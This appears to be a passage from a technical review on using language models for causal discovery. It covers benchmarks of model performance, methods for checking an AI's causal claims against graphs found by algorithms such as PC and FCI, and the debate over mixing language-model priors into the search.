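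In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies measurements of crystals, experiments on one crystal and predicts the resonance frequency of another. It must also state the causal graph, which has three to seven variables. The models tested were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3.5 with and without thinking. On six-variable systems with observational data alone, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92 percent of the time, but its graphs had an F1 of only 0.47. When it could also experiment, its accuracy fell to 80 percent and its F1 rose to 0.80. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the agent's causal graph is right. Agents also tended to stop with about half their experiments unused, and failed runs often ended with a graph and equation that contradicted the agent's own data. Asking for one check against those data raised accuracy on four-variable systems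 from 48 to 60 percent. Yang and colleagues did not report a classical algorithm's score on the task, so their results can't show whether agents or classical algorithms do better.

### Predicting how well an algorithm will do

An agent can also use PC or another algorithm to infer the graph. Zheng and colleagues argue that agents should not supply any edges themselves, but should explain the available methods and help users choose one. To do that, an agent needs some idea of how well each method will work on the user's data.

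Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to predict the precision, recall, F1 and SHD of PC, FCI, LiNGAM and NOTEARS. The data came from nine published networks, including Asia and ALARM, and four new simulated ones. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times on resampled data and checked whether a model's predicted range contained the average score. These are the shares of ranges that did:

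| Predictor | Share containing the average |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.4% |
| Random ranges | 36.5% |
| Rule based on past results | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.8% |

The eight models averaged 15.9 percent, which is poor, but the comparison with random ranges makes them look worse than they are because the measure rewards wide ranges. If the random baseline picks both ends of a range between 0 and 1 at random, its ranges will cover a third of the scale on average and contain a true score of 0.5 half the time. A predictor that always answered "between 0 and 1" would always be right but would be useless. If PC's true F1 were 0.58, a prediction of 0.60 to 0.70 would count as a failure and a random range of 0.2 to 0.9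 as a success, although the first is more useful. A fairer measure would penalise wide ranges as well as misses.

Venkatesh and colleagues also report that the models' ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the algorithms' 95 percent confidence intervals. Some of that width is appropriate, because in one of the three prompts the researchers requested a range covering 95 percent of typical runs. With 100 runs, such a range should be about ten times as wide as a confidence interval for the average.

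The prompts did not give the algorithms' settings or explain how undirected edges would be scored, and the models needed both. The CausalArena results showed that the scoring of undirected edges alone can change a correct PC output's F1 from 0 to 1. The models did worst on PC and FCI, the two algorithms that can leave edge directions undecided.

Venkatesh and colleagues attribute Claude's better result to memorised benchmark scores, but memorisation does not easily explain why Claude's ranges contained the average more often on the new simulated networks (47 percent) than on the published ones (36 percent). The study gives users good reason not to rely on these models' numerical forecasts. It is weaker evidence about whether the models can recognise when an algorithm's assumptions fail, which users often need to know.

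### Mistakes in data analysis, with and without code

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CausalPitfalls, a set of 75 simulated datasets built around common errors, such as overlooking a confounder or conditioning on a collider. Models answered either by reading the data directly or by writing code and interpreting its output. GPT-4o marked the answers against a rubric, and its marks differed from those of human statisticians by an average of 11 percent of the maximum mark.

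OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest overall score, 40.7 out of 100 without code and 43.0 with it. GPT-4.1 gained more from code, rising from 25.2 to 37.3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-chat and Mixtral-8x22B also improved. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B hardly changed. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did worse with code, partly because their programs often failed to run.

Using code helped less consistently on questions about causal discovery, which asked for the direction of an effect or how certain a structure was. GPT-4.1's score on these rose from 16.4 to 23.9, but o4-mini's fell from 37.0 to 26.7, although code had raised o4-mini's score on confounding from 41.4 to 62.0. A program can easily adjust for a known confounder, but to find the direction of an effect, the programmer has to choose which assumptions to make.

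A smaller test by Du and colleagues shows that names can override data in language models' answers. They gave models tables about a drink labelled either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", and the data showed it to be beneficial in some tables and harmful in others. The label would not have affected PC's output, because PC does not use variable names, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash classified HealthPlus as beneficial and UltraSugar as harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the drink as beneficial in all four cases.

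These models are now old, and newer agents do better on a related test. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives an agent a table and a story about how the variables affect one another, and asks it to analyse the data with code. Some questions have no answer, for example because an unmeasured variable confounds the effect, and the agent should decline to answer them. On tasks with a definite right answer, including those where the agent should decline, GPT-6 Astra was right 96 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 percent. GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 scored between 67 and 74 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 69 percent, partly because of refusals by its provider's safety filter. The story implies the causal graph, so these scores measure how well an agent reasons from a graph it has been told, which is easier than discovering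 one from the table.

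## Checking an AI's causal claim against a discovered graph

Language models generate many causal claims that nobody has tested by experiment. If a table of relevant data exists, an analyst can run PC, FCI or GES on it and compare the claim with the output. The comparison takes some care, because the output usually represents several graphs and may contain errors.

### From a claim to a verdict

"Coffee causes insomnia" could mean several things, and each is a different property of a graph:

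| Claim | What the graph must contain |
|---|---|
| X directly causes Y | An arrow from X to Y |
| X causes Y | A route along arrows from X to Y, of any length |
| X and Y are confounded | A third variable with a route to X that avoids Y and a route to Y that avoids X |
| X has no effect on Y | No route along arrows from X to Y |

The graph doesn't show the size or sign of an effect, so a reader can use it to check whether coffee affects sleep, but not whether coffee makes sleep worse.

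Next, the analyst has to match the claim to the data. A column for coffee purchases may be a poor measure of coffee drinking. A table of hospital patients may give the wrong answer about adults in general, because coffee or poor sleep may affect who goes to hospital. Claims from language models often don't specify a population, so the analyst may have to ask the model which population the claim covers.

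The analyst then runs the search and checks the claim in every graph that the output represents. The claim is supported if it holds in all of them, contradicted if it holds in none, and undetermined if it holds in some. (Corr2Cause's label "invalid" covers both of the last two verdicts.) These are the verdicts for the four-variable example, where the true graph is A → C ← B and C → D:

| Claim | PC | FCI |
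|---|---|---|
| A causes D | Supported | Undetermined |
| A directly causes D | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| D causes C | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| A causes C | Supported | Undetermined |
| A and C are confounded | Contradicted | Undetermined |
| C causes D | Supported | Supported |

PC's output represents a single graph here, so it settles every claim. FCI's output leaves open whether A affects C or only shares a hidden cause with it. PC contradicts the claim of confounding between A and C only because it assumes there are no hidden causes. An analyst who can't defend that assumption should report FCI's verdicts.

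A CPDAG can support a causal claim even when it has no path of arrows from the cause to the effect. Suppose that W affects X and Y, and both affect Z. The CPDAG has arrows from X and Y to Z, but only plain lines between W and each of X and Y. It still supports "W causes Z", because W is not a collider in any graph of the class. In every such graph, at least one of W's two lines must therefore be an arrow from W to X or Y, which leads on to Z.

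The verdict from a single run can also depend on chance. The usual remedy is to make many new tables, each as long as the original, by drawing rows from it at random with replacement, and to repeat the search on each one. With 60 rows from the four-variable example, PC misses the edge between A and C about half the time, and the true claim "A causes D" then comes out as contradicted. In other runs PC misses only the edge between B and C, which leaves the claim undetermined. If the verdict changes this much between runs, the analyst should not rely on any one of them.

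A verdict can be stable across resamples and still be wrong. In the window and heating example from the section on faithfulness, PC would reverse the arrow from the heating to the temperature in nearly every resample of a large table. The share of runs that support a claim is therefore not the probability that the claim is true.

### How far a verdict should move belief

Suppose that an algorithm reports half of the true edges and a tenth of the false ones. These figures are only illustrative. Before running it, an analyst gives a language model's claim that X directly causes Y a probability of 30 percent. If the algorithm reports the edge, Bayes' rule gives

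0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.68.

If the edge is absent, the probability falls only to 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.19. The algorithm is five times as likely to report the edge if the claim is true as if it is false. It is only 1.8 times as likely to omit the edge if the claim is false as if it is true. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

| Probability before | Edge found | Edge absent |
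|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 6% |
| 30% | 68% | 19% |
| 70% | 92% | 56% |

A claim that was probable beforehand can therefore remain more likely than not even after the algorithm fails to find the edge.

The two error rates vary greatly between algorithms and datasets. In the wind tunnel test described earlier, PC found 4 of the 42 true arrows and reported 4 of roughly 1,000 false ones. At those rates, a claim that starts at 30 percent probability would rise to about 91 percent if PC reported the arrow and fall only to about 28 percent if it did not.

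However, the false causal claims that language models make often link variables that are related in some other way. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026) examined the false arrows that three models proposed for 26 published networks. In 31 percent of cases the first variable did affect the second, but only through others, and in 30 percent the two variables shared a common cause. Only 7 percent were true arrows reversed. Pairs of the first two kinds are usually correlated, so PC has to find the right separating set before it can delete the edge, and it will probably make more mistakes on them than on unrelated pairs. If the algorithm reported a quarter of such false edges instead of a tenth, finding the edge would raise the probability that the claim is true from 30 percent to only 46 percent.

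Running a second algorithm on the same table adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same chance correlation can mislead both algorithms. If PC and GES made independent errors at the original rates, an edge in both outputs would raise the probability that the claim is true from 30 percent to 91 percent. The analyst would also count the same evidence twice if the AI had taken its claim from a study of the same data.

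### Testing the independences a proposed graph implies

When a language model proposes a whole graph, an analyst can test it without running a search. The analyst lists the independences the graph implies under the causal Markov condition and tests each one on the data.

Suppose a model proposes A → C → D ← B for the four-variable data, which wrongly has B causing D rather than causing C. This graph implies that B and C are independent, with or without conditioning on A. Both implications are false, and 1,000 rows of data would easily show it.

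It is hard to decide how many violations of a graph's implied independences are too many in real data. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) used tests at the 5 percent level to check three graphs that experts broadly accept. The data violated 8 percent of the implied independences for the Sachs cell-signalling graph, 22 percent for a graph of a cloud computing system and 50 percent for a graph of car fuel consumption. Hidden common causes can produce violations even when every arrow is right. The tests may also reject independence too often.

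Eulig and colleagues therefore compare the graph with copies that have the variable names shuffled. Each copy has the same shape and implies the same number of independences, but between different variables. The p-value is the share of copies with no more violations than the original. All three accepted graphs had many violations, but significantly fewer than their shuffled copies at the 5 percent level.

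The method also checks whether the graph can be falsified at all. If more than 5 percent of the shuffled copies are Markov equivalent to the original, the independences it implies are not distinctive enough for a test at that level. Otherwise, a p-value above 0.05 counts as falsifying the graph. A lower p-value means only that the test gave no evidence against the graph.

The test has few permutations to compare when a graph is small. Four names can be arranged in 24 ways, including the original order. For the true four-variable graph, two of these (8.3 percent) give the same graph because A and B play the same role, so the graph is not falsifiable at the 5 percent level. For the wrong graph A → C → D ← B, only the original order (4.2 percent) gives an equivalent graph, so this graph is falsifiable. With perfect independence tests, its p-value is 8.3 percent, because swapping A and B produces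 as few violations as the original order. The test therefore rejects this graph at the 5 percent level but would not reject it at the 10 percent level.

Eulig and colleagues simulated experts who made varying numbers of mistakes on larger graphs. On average, the test rejected graphs with at least one error for every two true arrows on the three real datasets, but only those with about three errors or more for every two on simulated data.

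The test can't detect a wrong direction if the proposed graph and the true one are Markov equivalent, as D → C → A and A → C → D are. It is also poor at detecting unnecessary arrows. For example, adding A → D to the true four-variable graph only removes some of the implied independences, and the data still satisfy the rest. This is a serious weakness because language models tend to propose too many arrows.

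The test works better for a graph a model drew from variable names than for one PC found in the same table. PC builds its graph to fit the independences it finds, so agreement with those independences is not further evidence for the graph. Eulig and colleagues point out that only independences the algorithm neither used nor implied could support such a graph.

### Checking whether an algorithm contradicts itself

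Before using an algorithm's graph to judge a claim, an analyst can check the algorithm for consistency. In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) propose running it on different subsets of the variables and comparing the results. If the algorithm's assumptions hold and the dataset is large enough, the results should all fit a single causal system.

In the window and heating example, suppose the table also records sunshine, which warms the room but does not affect the heating. GES draws an arrow from the temperature to the heating when it is run on the columns for the window, the heating and the temperature. It reverses the arrow when it is run on the heating, the temperature and sunshine. At least one of these results is wrong, but an analyst who ran GES only on the first set of columns would see no sign of the conflict.

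Faller and colleagues turn the amount of disagreement into a score. In one version, they work out what the graph from the full table implies for each subset, then count the differences between that and the graph the algorithm finds on the subset. In another, for linear relations, they count the pairs of variables for which the graphs imply conflicting causal effects.

They tested the second version on 100 simulated datasets with an algorithm that allows for hidden causes. Higher disagreement was correlated with more errors in the full graph, with a partial correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for the density of the true graph. The score could also help choose between two settings of the algorithm. The setting with less disagreement gave the more accurate graph in 68 percent of datasets and the less accurate one in 28 percent.

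Low disagreement does not guarantee accuracy. Faller and colleagues describe a useless algorithm that sorts variables by a simple statistic, draws an arrow from each to all later ones, and adds a possible hidden cause for every pair. Its graphs never contradict each other because they don't specify the size of any effect. An algorithm can also return the right graph for the full table and fail on a subset. The score therefore measures how much to trust an algorithm on a particular dataset and cannot show whether a particular claim is right. Faller and colleagues give no threshold for acceptable disagreement.

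### Counting wrong effects instead of wrong edges

Someone who plans to act on a model's graph may care more about the effects it predicts than about its arrows. Peters and Bühlmann introduced a measure based on those effects in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013). For each ordered pair of variables, X and Y, it tests whether an analyst using the proposed graph would infer the right effect of X on Y.

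The analyst calculates the effect by adjusting for the direct causes of X in the proposed graph, or assumes no effect if Y is one of those causes. A pair counts as an error if this gives the wrong answer for at least one distribution that the true graph allows. The structural intervention distance is the number of such pairs. Here are three graphs for the four-variable example, each one edit away from the truth:

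| Change to the true graph | SHD | Wrong effects, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Add A → D | 1 | 0 |
| Remove C → D | 1 | 3 |
| Reverse C → D | 1 | 4 |

The unnecessary arrow from A to D does no harm here, because it only makes the analyst adjust for A when estimating the effect of D on other variables. Reversing C → D is worse, because the analyst would conclude that C has no effect on D and that D affects A, B and C.

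SID is therefore useful for checking "A causes D" but not "A directly causes D". It penalizes unnecessary arrows only lightly, while SHD does the same for graphs with few arrows. For example, a graph with every possible arrow has a SID of zero if all the arrows follow the true causal order.

For a CPDAG, SID is a range. If the table lacks B, the correct output A — C — D could have from 0 to 6 wrong effects out of 6, depending on which graph in the class is true. The range fairly describes the uncertainty left by the data, but it makes two CPDAGs hard to compare.

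SID also depends on which graph is the reference. If the true graph contained A → D and the proposed graph omitted it, the distance would be 2 instead of 0. Averaging the two directions does not make SID an ordinary distance. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) gives three graphs for which the average violates the triangle inequality, because the distance from the first to the third is greater than the distance from the first to the second plus the distance from the second to the third.

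Unlike the previous two checks, SID needs a reference graph. If the reference is a discovered graph, SID measures how much the two graphs differ in the causal effects they imply, and either graph could be wrong.

### Searches that include a model's opinions

All these checks assume that the data and the language model are separate sources, but many recent methods combine them to get a more accurate graph. *Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, a 2025 survey by Wan, Lu and colleagues, distinguishes hard constraints, which the graph must satisfy, from soft ones, which raise or lower its score. The search can't correct a language model's mistakes if they are imposed as hard constraints.

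*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* describes a method from February 2026 that uses formal argumentation, in which a program searches conflicting statements for a set that is consistent. A language model reads the variable names and descriptions and lists arrows that must or must not exist. It does this five times, and the program keeps only the constraints that appear in all five lists. A required arrow takes effect only if a version of PC has kept an edge between the two variables, so the model can direct edges but not add them. If the constraints and independences conflict, the program drops the least certain independences until some DAG fits the rest.

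The researchers tested the method on 54 random graphs whose variables came from CauseNet, a database of causal statements on the web. With 5,000 rows of simulated data, these were the average F1 scores:

| Variables | Argumentation, data only | With the model's constraints | PC variant, data only | With the same constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
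| 15 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The constraints helped in every case, but the gains were small with 10 or 15 variables. When the model's constraints were poor and the independences were good, adding the constraints lowered F1 by 0.12 on average. The test also favoured the model, because another language model had written the variable descriptions after seeing the true graph, and the true arrows were causal statements that people had already published on the web.

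In August 2026, Kitson and Constantinou combined the two sources by averaging. For each pair of variables, they record the probabilities of an arrow in each direction, an undirected edge and no edge. One set of probabilities comes from PC and two score-based algorithms, run on several samples of 10,000 rows. The other comes from 18 answers by three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The method gives the two sets equal weight and keeps edges with an average probability of at least 0.3, except those that would complete a loop.

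The combined graph had a higher F1 than the better of its two sources in 22 of the 26 networks, and the average gain across all 26 was 0.056. The algorithms found 80 percent of the true edges, while the models found 60 percent. But the models had the right direction for 96 percent of the edges they found, compared with 77 percent for the algorithms. The algorithms' figure includes edges whose direction can't be determined from independences, so the program had to pick one arbitrarily.

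Some of the models' accuracy might come from memorising the published networks. Kitson and Constantinou renamed the variables to make this less likely, for example changing "asia" to "endemic_travel". They also had a language model rate how recognisable each network was, and found no clear link between its ratings and the gains.

*Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* describes a third method, which handles data that arrive in batches and allows for hidden causes. FCI produces a graph from each batch, and a language model then suggests a type for the most uncertain edges. Once the model has given the same answer often enough, the program treats it as background knowledge for the next batch. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method had the highest average F1 on all six datasets. It raised F1 over the best version of FCI alone from 0.29 to 0.67 on Asia and from 0.67 to 0.85 on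 the burglar alarm graph, but only from 0.37 to 0.43 on the larger CHILD network. The first two are small textbook graphs that may well have been in the model's training data.

### The objection to mixing them

A more accurate graph is not necessarily a better check. Suppose a language model wrongly claims that A directly causes D, and it and similar models give the arrow a probability of 0.7. Suppose also that every algorithm removes the arrow on every sample. Under Kitson and Constantinou's rule, the average is 0.35, so the arrow still enters the final graph. An analyst checking the claim against this graph would find it confirmed, even though all the evidence from the data was against it.

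Zheng and colleagues object to such methods because, once a model has supplied edges, directions or priors, a reader can't tell whether an arrow reflects the data, a common belief in the training text, the wording of a prompt or an invented mechanism. They argue that an arrow's origin is part of its meaning. The problem also arises when an agent makes less obvious choices, such as dropping a column, or directing an ambiguous edge to make the graph easier to read.

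The causal-learn+ platform keeps AI agents out of the search for a causal graph and records their suggestions separately from the user's decisions. A suggestion becomes a constraint only if the user explicitly approves it. Users can then see where the constraint came from, but it may still be false, and a user who approves every suggestion will get the same graph as a method that applies them automatically.

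Wu and colleagues add that priors from language models undermine the algorithms' guarantees. PC's tests require a statistic whose distribution is known when two variables are independent, and adjusting the statistic to include a prior changes that distribution. For score-based methods, they argue that adding a term for the prior to the score mixes quantities on different scales.

The second argument is too broad. Bayes' rule requires adding the logarithm of a prior probability to the logarithm of the likelihood, and Bayesian scores have included such a term since the 1990s. Adding it becomes a problem if the model's numbers are not reliable probabilities, and the evidence on stated confidence in the section on variable names suggests that they often are not.

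A bad prior does more harm when there is less data. If a model's 90 percent confidence in an arrow adds ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 to the score, that outweighs BIC's penalty for an extra edge, which is 2.05 with 60 rows of data. GES would then add the arrow even if the data showed no sign of it. With 1,000 rows, the penalty is 3.45, so the arrow would need some support from the data. But no amount of data can correct a wrong direction within an equivalence class, because the graphs in the class fit the data equally well and even a tiny bonus decides between them.

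In an experiment with GPT-4 on 14 standard networks, Wu and colleagues found that with soft constraints, the search rejected only a small share of the model's wrong claims. They would let a model guide the search, for example by suggesting which edges to try, as long as the data determine which to keep. Their own method does not fully follow this rule, because it begins by removing pairs that the model rates as very unlikely to be causally related. If the search never reconsiders such a pair, the model's rating alone has in effect ruled out an edge.

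### When a mixed graph can still test a claim

People who want the best graph for planning an experiment have good reason to use everything they know, including an AI model's suggestions. Those suggestions can be wrong, but so can the constraints that human experts have supplied for decades. To test a claim, however, the analyst needs a graph that could have contradicted it.

In the four-variable example without B, PC returns A — C — D, which leaves "C causes D" undetermined. If a model supplies the arrow C → D, the verdict changes to supported, but only because the claim was an input. If the analyst instead knows that A causes C, perhaps from an earlier experiment, rule R1 gives C → D. This does test the claim, because if D had caused C, A and D would have been independent, and PC would have returned A → C ← D, which contradicts it.

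As a safeguard, the analyst can remove the claim and anything that implies it from the constraints, then run the search again. In the example, removing C → D is enough in the first case. But if a model had also supplied A → C, the analyst would need another reason to believe that arrow, because the verdict on C → D would then depend on it. If the verdict changes when the model's constraints are removed, the analyst should report the claim as conditional on them.

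Taking the constraints from a different language model is a limited safeguard. Two models trained on much of the same text may make the same error, and the second model's constraints would then support the first model's false claim. Known time order or random assignment is a safer source of constraints, because neither depends on what people have written about the variables.
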